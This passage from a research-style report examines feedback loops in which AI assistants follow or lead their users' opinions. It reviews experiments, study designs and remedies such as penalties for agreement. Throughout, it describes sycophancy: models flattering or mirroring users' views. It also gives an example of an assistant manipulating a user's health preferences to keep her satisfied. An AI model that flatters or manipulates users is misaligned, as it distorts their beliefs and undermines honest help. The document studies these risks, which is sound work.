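where T is the number of concepts in the tree and t is the size of the smallest branch that holds both members of a randomly chosen pair. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If no pair shares any branch smaller than the whole tree, diversity is 1. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, it is 0.5, and if all the concepts are identical, it is 0.

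The average weights close pairs heavily. If one pair in a thousand is the same concept twice, and all the other pairs are unrelated, diversity also falls to about 0.5. A few people sending many similar messages could therefore lower it sharply. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others. Most of the removed conversations seemed to come from software using the site as a free service. Smaller batches of repeated messages would have stayed in the data.

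They then looked for sudden changes in a trend's slope on the dates when the website switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new model caused it. The trend in the diversity of value-laden concepts bent downward at all three switches with enough data, and each bend was statistically significant.

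The trends over the whole period were less consistent. Value-laden diversity fell among conversations with GPT-4 but rose among those with GPT-3.5. The rise is compatible with the kinks, because diversity that rises more slowly after a switch also bends downward. But it means that users' ideas didn't narrow everywhere people used a chatbot.

The mix of users could also have changed, so the researchers followed 181 heavy users individually, adjusting for time, language and several other factors. Each switch again seemed to reduce value-laden diversity, but if switches had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The estimates from five other combinations of measures and filters were also negative, but only two were significant, and the p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.98. Qiu and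 colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

### Other explanations for the kinks

Topic diversity doesn't measure slant. If everyone who asked about rent limits changed sides, their messages could still contain exactly the same concepts. Diversity could also fall without anyone changing their mind, for example if a housing crisis made rents a common subject.

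Even a real narrowing of ideas could happen without a loop. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 writers who used AI assistance, and their language became less diverse under all three mechanisms it compared. Retraining the shared model on the writers' output made diversity fall faster and further. A loop should therefore reduce diversity more than leading alone would, but a fall alone doesn't show which of them caused it. In the simulation, more diversity survived when the model adapted more to individual writers, so a loop that worked through mirroring might hardly affect a measure like the one for WildChat.

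There is also little reason to think that WildChat's users trained the models they later used. The website accessed the models through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use them. OpenAI says it has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and WildChat's conversations began the following month. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general, whose conversations OpenAI does train on. But Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, warns that the site mostly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that users would avoid elsewhere.

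Two of the three switches were between versions of GPT-3.5 whose training text predates ChatGPT. Microsoft's *gpt-35-turbo-16k* gives September 2021 as the end of the training data for the March 2023 version. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613* gives the same date for a long-context form of the June 2023 version, and OpenRouter's *OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k* gives it for the January 2024 version. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so the pretraining text can't include anything people wrote under its influence. Ratings could still have entered later in training, since a knowledge cutoff needn't apply to them, but nothing in the WildChat data shows that they did.

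New versions also differ in ways unrelated to users' opinions, so a switch between versions is a poor proxy for training on newer human opinion. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 was better at following requested formats, and OpenAI intended that month's version of GPT-4 to leave fewer tasks unfinished. A model that handles formats better might attract developers who send many similar requests, which would affect the diversity measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that new versions of several companies' models could grade essays quite differently from the old ones, and that the direction of the change varied even within one family of models.

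Other events may also have happened close to the switches. A new school term or an election campaign can change within days what people ask about. Two of the three new versions date from January 2024, so a single event that winter might explain both kinks. Researchers could check for this by looking for kinks on dates when the website didn't change its models, much as Martin and Yurukoglu looked for an effect of Fox News before it could have had one.

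### A loop in the laboratory

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which a bias passed from people to a machine and then to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

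The researchers trained an image classifier on those answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then judged other groups of faces. After each judgment, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing any of its answers, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. These figures count only their first judgment of each group, made before they saw the classifier's answer for it, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

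The bias roughly doubled after one pass through the loop, from 3 percentage points in the original participants to 6 in the new ones. When people replaced the classifier, the bias didn't grow. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the classifier disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

The classifier exaggerated the bias in its training labels because the labels were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it classified every group as sad. There was no other pattern to learn, so always choosing the slightly more common label gave it the best chance of being right. Strong approval training can exaggerate a majority among raters in a similar way.

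Glickman and Sharot didn't train another classifier on the second group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept doubling, levelled off or faded. No group interacted with a classifier trained on its own answers. The questions about faces also had correct answers, unlike most political questions.

In another experiment, participants estimated what share of a group of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 percentage points raised participants' own later estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A survey that asks users whether an assistant has changed their minds could therefore miss much of its influence.

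Glickman and Sharot also used a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. People who saw some of these pictures became more likely to pick a white man as the likely financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. The image generator did not learn from the participants, so this experiment tested only whether the AI leads people.

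Later experiments have had inconsistent results. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports that stereotypes can reverse as well as grow when people interact with generative AI. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews two experiments from the same year on mixed networks of people and AI models. In one, AI-only groups lost diversity as they rewrote stories, while mixed groups kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. The other found preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks.

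Researchers have also tested the model's side of the loop over many rounds. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output mostly kept a trait at the same strength or gradually lost it. The trait could grow when each round of preference training started from the previous round's model and rewarded the trait again, but it did not grow when each round started from the original model. The formula for approval training predicts the same difference.

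### Do users' ratings change with use?

For the loop to work through approval, an assistant must change what its users approve of. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it friendlier or more distant, and randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths of this change. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves.

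At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, because people had grown tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the distant ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings typical of training overstate how much people will like friendly behaviour later.

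A developer that trained on the later ratings would therefore have less reason to make the next version friendlier, and the loop would weaken the trait. Rewarding continued use could have a different result, because people who talked to the friendlier versions became more attached to them and more interested in AI companionship. The trial couldn't settle this, since its models never learned from the ratings.

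*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which people had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, some about assigned personal topics. ChatGPT's emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a model for advice on each of five days, with or without personalisation. Several changes in how people used the model came mainly from repeated exposure, whether or not the model was personalised. Comparing users before and after a new version therefore requires a similar group that kept the old version.

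Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, plan to measure both directions of influence in the same conversations. Participants first tell an AI interviewer where they think public approval of President Trump's policies on trade and the economy is heading. They then estimate the chance that each approval rating will rise over the next month. Most participants get help from an AI assistant, and for a random half of these, the assistant can read their interview.

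If this assistant gives higher estimates to people who already expected a rise, it is mirroring them. If participants' final estimates also end up further apart, the mirroring has influenced them. Together, these findings would show a loop within a conversation, from user to assistant and back to the same user, but not one that passes through training. Thaler and Wang registered the trial in August 2026 and plan to include 1,000 participants, but there are no results yet.

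### Borrowing the designs of media research

Economists distinguished news outlets following their audiences from outlets leading them by finding changes that began with only one of the two. The table lists five comparable changes for assistants and their users.

| Change | Closest study of news | Direction isolated | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer replaces its raters but keeps its users | Church attendance and newspaper slant | Raters to assistant | Developer and labelling company |
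| One assistant becomes the default on a device or at work | Fox News's channel numbers | Assistant to users | Device makers, employers and developers |
| Developer imposes a new rule on answers | Associated Press's ban on "illegal immigrant" | Assistant to users | Developer, though outsiders can test answers and survey users |
| Developer leaves some users' ratings out of training | None | Users to assistant | Developer |
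| Users get different versions at random | Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN | Assistant to users | Developer, or researchers with their own chatbot |

Suppose a developer moves its labelling work to another country to save money, which changes the raters' politics but not the users'. A later shift in the assistant's slant may then be due to the new raters. The comparison fails if the new raters also receive different instructions, or if the developer changes other training data at the same time. A cleaner test is to train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, using ratings from two different groups. Researchers outside the companies can do this with open-weight models and without any users. However, it would measure only how far ratings can move a model, not how much weight a particular company gives them.

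Replacing paid labellers affects a commercial assistant only if the company relies on them. When users rate the assistant, its slant can change who rates it. For example, if conservatives stop using an assistant because it leans left, the remaining raters will be more liberal on average.

A default assistant works like a low channel number, because many people use whichever one is already on their phone. But people choose their phones, and buyers of different brands may already differ in politics. It would be better to compare owners of the same phone who received a new default assistant in different months because the manufacturer updated devices in batches. Owners who had already switched to another assistant could serve as a check, as satellite subscribers did for Fox, because their opinions shouldn't change when the default does. The old and new defaults would also need to give users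 noticeably different answers, which is less likely when assistants mirror their users.

A new rule, such as a ban on taking sides about abortion, changes the assistant without any change in its users. The rule's effect can be hard to isolate, though, because companies often introduce rules together with new models, and sometimes in response to public opinion or a government. If every user gets the rule on the same day, there is also no obvious comparison group. Researchers could compare topics the rule covers with topics it doesn't, or ask the developer to introduce the rule to some users earlier than others.

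Withholding randomly chosen users' ratings from training wouldn't work for a shared assistant. Those users would have the same average opinions as everyone else, so leaving them out would hardly change which answers get high ratings, and they would still receive the same model as everybody. The developer would instead have to pick a group with distinctive views, train one copy of the model with that group's ratings and one without, and compare the answers. Random selection does work when an assistant adapts to each person separately, because an excluded user's ratings then no longer affect that user's own answers.

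Existing privacy settings can't replace such an experiment. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the company uses personal accounts' conversations for training by default, but users can opt out. Because users choose whether to opt out, those who do may differ from the rest in age, work or politics. Opting out also doesn't cover conversations that a user rates. Business accounts are excluded by default, so individual employees don't make the choice, but people ask an assistant different questions at work.

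Randomly assigning people to versions is the most reliable way to measure leading. It can still go wrong if people drop out of one group more often, use other assistants or discuss what they learned with people in the other group. The versions should also differ in slant and little else. Kirk and colleagues' method is useful for this because it let them adjust one trait by degrees, and they found that the model's answers remained about equally coherent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a commercial chatbot's answers before users see them.

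To observe the full loop, a developer would have to combine these methods over several rounds of training. For example, it could randomly divide similar towns into two sets and give each town its own copy of an assistant. In one set, each copy would train on its own town's latest ratings. In the other, the copies would keep training on ratings from before the experiment. If opinions moved further in the towns with fresh ratings, the feedback would be the cause. An ordinary trial that compares an old version with a new one can't show this, because it ends before users' changed opinions reach the next model.

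### How many people would it take?

Small effects need very large studies. For a yes-or-no opinion, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × P(1 − P) / d²

where P is the share who say yes and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. With opinion near 50%, a difference of 21 percentage points needs about 90 people per group, while a difference of one point needs about 39,000.

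Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla estimated those two effects for one open conversation and for eight weeks of covert argument. They had 3,160 participants in three groups. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them on a yes-or-no question could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. Researchers can detect smaller effects if they also ask for opinions beforehand. If those earlier answers have a correlation of 0.8 with later ones, detecting a one-point effect takes about 14,000 participants per group instead of 39,000. But the study is still better evidence against a large effect than for an effect of exactly one point.

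Studying defaults takes even more people, because most people don't change what they use when the default changes. If a new default leads an extra 20% of phone owners to use an assistant, and using it moves their opinions by one point, the average across all owners moves by only 0.2 points. Detecting a change that small would take nearly a million people per group.

The loop's own contribution could be just as hard to detect. In the two-equation model, when an assistant mostly follows its users (p = 0.75, q = 0.2 and g = 1), feedback would eventually turn a one-point push on users into 1.18 points. A study would need about 1.3 million people per group to detect the extra 0.18 points. The experiment with towns would need even more, because people in the same town share an assistant, local news and one another's company, so each extra person from a town adds less information than someone from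 a new town would.

Only companies with very large numbers of users could easily run a study of this size. Trials that measure engagement, like Meta's, wouldn't be enough, because researchers testing the loop would also have to ask people what they think.

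## What can weaken the loop?

Developers can weaken the loop by making the assistant follow its users less closely, by making it influence them less, or by strengthening an influence from outside both. Most of these remedies reduce users' approval, and a strong outside influence can tie both the assistant and its users to the developer's views or to the past. Nobody has tested any of these remedies on a full loop between an assistant and real users.

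### Taking points off for agreement

Approval training makes agreement more common when agreeing answers tend to have higher scores. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering those scores by just enough to cancel the increase. Under their rule, the trained model may not agree with the user more often than the starting model did on questions that imply a false belief. Of the possible models that obey this rule, they choose the one closest to the result of ordinary training, so that it keeps as much as possible of what else it learned from the ratings.

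They prove that only one model fits this description, and that a developer can produce it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

penalty = ln(A / C) / β

Here β is the optimisation strength, A is the average of e^(β × score) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and C is the same average over its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, the penalty equals the half-point gap in score between agreeing answers and corrections, and the model keeps agreeing 40% of the time instead of rising to 64%.

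When scores vary, the right penalty depends on how strongly the developer trains the assistant. In the earlier example where one correction in ten is brilliant, the right penalty is 0.40 at a training strength of 0.5. At a strength of 2 it is zero, because training already makes agreement rarer.

The penalty stops training from adding agreement but doesn't remove what the starting model already had. This is a serious limit, since the open models that Yang and colleagues tracked sided with users well over half the time before preference training began. Calculating a separate penalty for every question would also take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all questions that imply a false belief. Agreement then stays level only on average and could rise on some questions while falling on others.

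Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-N selection. It is still unclear whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

A developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, such as another language model acting as judge. An answer can support a user's view through its choice of facts alone. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. On contested issues like rent limits, there is no false belief to trigger the penalty, so the developer would have to decide which questions the penalty covers.

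### Changing whose approval counts

Giving users' ratings less weight is a simpler way to make the assistant follow users less. In the earlier example, where flattery gains one point from users' ratings and loses half a point on the primary reward, flattery raises the combined reward only if the ratings carry more than a third of the weight. But ratings also help a developer find unhelpful answers, and users may like the resulting assistant less.

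Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found evidence of that second drawback. They had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 readers judged the writers without knowing who had used it. Writers came across as more opinionated, competent and privileged when they used AI. They objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions, users were less likely to accept the text. A company that acts on people's considered objections may therefore lose customers to one that follows their immediate choices.

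A developer could instead have people rate responses to prompts they didn't write. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement less when someone else wrote the prompt, but these raters may still have absorbed the assistant's views by using it at home. To break the loop, the developer needs raters whose opinions the assistant hasn't changed. In the two-equation model, such raters act like part of the fixed standard, because what the assistant tells its users doesn't affect the ratings. However, the assistant then follows the raters' opinions instead of the users'.

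Raters who don't use AI assistants are also getting harder to find, and they may differ from users in age or politics. Favourable attitudes toward AI can make people check its work less carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if they viewed AI more favourably, or if a correction took extra effort. The report's summary doesn't cover whether using an assistant makes people view AI more favourably, but developers have reason to check raters' work against known answers.

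Requiring approval from people who disagree with each other lets users keep rating but removes the larger side's advantage. Stray and colleagues propose a target called maximum equal approval, which gives both sides the same weight whatever their size. If an assistant converts some opponents of rent limits, the target does not change as long as the remaining opponents judge answers as before. If those who remain are the firmest opponents, the target would shift slightly toward them.

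In the PARETO ratings, balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval on average, though much more on abortion. Stray and colleagues did not train a model on this target or measure whether balanced answers change opinions. Someone also has to define the sides for each issue, since many disagreements in their data didn't follow the usual liberal–conservative line. A small group has as much say as a large one unless the developer makes approval proportional to each side's size, which brings back some of the feedback.

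Equal approval also suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts. Stray and colleagues deliberately asked whether to tax carbon, for example, not whether the climate is changing. On a factual question, an assistant could earn equal approval by hiding the truth from the side that has it wrong. Stray and colleagues suggest that scrutiny from opposing sides will encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

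### Changing how the assistant answers

An assistant that presents opposing considerations still influences its users, but it tends to move their views toward the middle, as Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant did. The main drawback is that some users see balance as a fault. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study rarely disliked the balanced answers, but they criticised them more often than other answers for treating both sides as equally reasonable.

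Rewording what the user has typed can reduce mirroring. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied how users phrased their messages. Models were substantially more sycophantic toward statements than toward questions, and sycophancy increased when users expressed greater certainty or phrased a claim as their own belief. Sycophancy fell more reliably when the model first turned a statement such as "I'm sure rent limits work" into "Do rent limits work?" and then answered the question than when it was simply told not to be sycophantic.

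Rewording to remove signs of users' politics leaves the assistant's default slant in place. If it removed every trace of conservative users' politics, GPT-5.5 would probably give them the more liberal answers on abortion that it gave Timoneda's users who had revealed nothing. The assistant would then give all users answers with the same slant instead of mirroring each user's views. Rewording would also do little about what the assistant has already stored in memory about a user's politics, and it can remove context that the user wanted the assistant to consider.

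Warnings have had mixed results. Mor Naaman, a co-author of the 2026 experiments with biased writing assistants, told Scientific American that the team cautioned people before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped". A warning that described ChatGPT as leaning left or right did make it less persuasive, perhaps because people then knew which way to correct, which they can't learn from a general warning about bias.

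Other ways of describing an assistant may also change how people use it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports lower reliance, but people may rely on an assistant less and still absorb its slant. A warning that works can also make users discount accurate answers.

### Written rules and checkable facts

In the two-equation model, strengthening the written standard moved the assistant a lot but its users only a little. So a standard can keep an assistant steady without much effect on users, unless they rely heavily on the assistant.

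Checking answers against facts can weaken the loop without relying on the developer's opinions. Shapira and colleagues point out that a program that rewards a wrong answer for agreeing with the user has a fault that someone can fix. A reward model that does the same, however, may be correctly representing what its raters prefer. But rewarding correct answers doesn't automatically reduce sycophancy elsewhere. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during training on answers that a program could check, perhaps because those checks didn't test how it treated opinions.

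Facts can't settle disagreements about values. Researchers can estimate how many tenants keep their homes because of rent limits and how many flats landlords don't build because of them. Two people who accept both estimates may still disagree about whether current tenants matter more than future ones.

### When the past becomes the anchor

A fixed standard stops drift by anchoring the assistant to something other than its current users. The assistant and its users then move toward the developer's values if the developer wrote the standard, or toward what users used to want if it came from old ratings or an old user profile.

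*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, models how personal assistants can pull users toward their past values. Each simulated user has an assistant that continually updates its estimate of the user's values. Because the assistant averages over past behaviour, this estimate is always somewhat out of date. Users move partly toward the estimate, partly toward their neighbours' values and partly toward the values that work best in current social conditions, which keep changing. Their values also shift through some random exploration. The assistant is static in the sense that its pull on the user has a fixed strength.

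Without neighbours or random exploration, this is the two-equation model with no written standard and a moving e, the position that outside influences favour. If e moves by v in each round, users eventually trail it by

lag = (v / k) × (1 + h / f)

where k is how quickly users adapt to conditions, h is the assistant's pull on them and f is how quickly the assistant learns. The table uses the paper's default values for v (0.002) and k (0.05).

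| Assistant's pull, h | Assistant's learning speed, f | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Users may not notice that they and the assistant are both falling behind changing social norms, because the gap between user and assistant is only v / f, however strong the assistant's pull. At a learning speed of 0.1, that gap is 0.02, and the model's usage formula gives a 99.8% chance that the user keeps consulting the assistant. If norms respond to what people think, the delay also slows the change in norms.

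The researchers also simulated a sudden, large change in conditions. Users recovered quickly when the assistant's pull was 0.1, but at 0.5 they were still far behind when the simulation ended 120 rounds later. The researchers describe these users as trapped, but they also prove that the gap left by a single shock eventually closes, so in this model the users are recovering very slowly. At the default settings, their equations imply that the gap eventually halves about every 14 rounds without an assistant, every 30 with a pull of 0.1 and every 90 with a pull of 0.5.

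The model also assumes that keeping up with social conditions is good. It measures people's success by how closely their values fit those conditions, so anything that slows their adaptation counts as a loss. The researchers acknowledge that societies can change for the worse, for example by eroding human rights protections, and that an assistant tied to older values might then protect people.

An extension of the model adds fixed values chosen by the developer. Suppose conditions favour +1 for one group and −1 for another, the developer's values are at 0, and those values pull on each assistant as strongly as its user does. At the default settings, with no contact between the groups, users settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The researchers see a risk that smaller cultures will become less distinctive, though someone worried about polarisation might welcome the result.

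The researchers prefer an assistant that weakens its pull on users and learns faster when a user's values no longer fit the conditions. To build one, a developer would have to know which values the conditions call for. The researchers accept that the assistant would have to rely on indirect signals instead, and that rapid adjustment could make it swing back and forth.

Stable standards are still worth having because, without one, a loop can amplify a view that happened to be in the majority early on. A published standard also lets people see which values the developer chose and argue for different ones, which is much harder when those values are implicit in millions of ratings. The public can also help write the standard. In a 2024 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues drew a model's principles from public deliberation. The model showed less bias on nine social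 dimensions and did equally well on standard tests.

Much depends on what the standard requires assistants to do. Requiring them to support rent limits would hold everyone to one conclusion, but a rule that they must give both sides' best arguments can stay the same for decades while the arguments, and people's conclusions, change.

### Which changes should an assistant follow?

A developer who wants an assistant to keep up with its users needs to distinguish their legitimate changes of mind from changes the assistant caused. Researchers first worked on a version of this problem in recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences before its release. They compared the predicted changes with "natural"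 shifts, those that would occur if the recommender chose items at random.

They then trained a recommender to do well on three measures at once: engagement as judged by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed naturally. The table compares this recommender with one that maximised only long-term engagement.

| Engagement judged by | Ordinary system | Penalised system |
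|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised system lost about 30% of ordinary engagement but served users far better by the other two measures. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the researchers trained the system on those measures. The users were also simulated, and the researchers designed the setting so that manipulating preferences would be rewarded.

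For an assistant, the nearest equivalent of natural change is the change in opinion among a randomly chosen group of people who don't use it. Suppose support for rent limits rises from 50% to 56% among users and from 50% to 54% in this comparison group. The assistant then caused two points of the rise among users. The developer could cancel those two points by giving opponents' ratings about 8% more weight. This corrects the average but doesn't show which users changed their minds because of the assistant. The assistant's influence can also reach the comparison group, who may read things that other people wrote with AI. Röttger and colleagues found that AI writing persuaded readers more when it distorted the writer's opinions more.

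Even a perfect comparison would show only what the assistant caused, and some of that influence may be welcome, since people go to teachers and therapists because they want to change. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how a person would have changed without the system. By that definition, both telling users about good new housing research and hiding it from them count as influence.

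In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. She may have reconsidered, or the assistant may have soothed her worries about her health because training had rewarded it for keeping her satisfied. Her request is the same either way, so the developer can't tell which happened from her current preferences. The developer would need a record of what the assistant told her and a standard for judging whether it was fair. Asking Alice may not be enough, since the assistant could have influenced her answer too.
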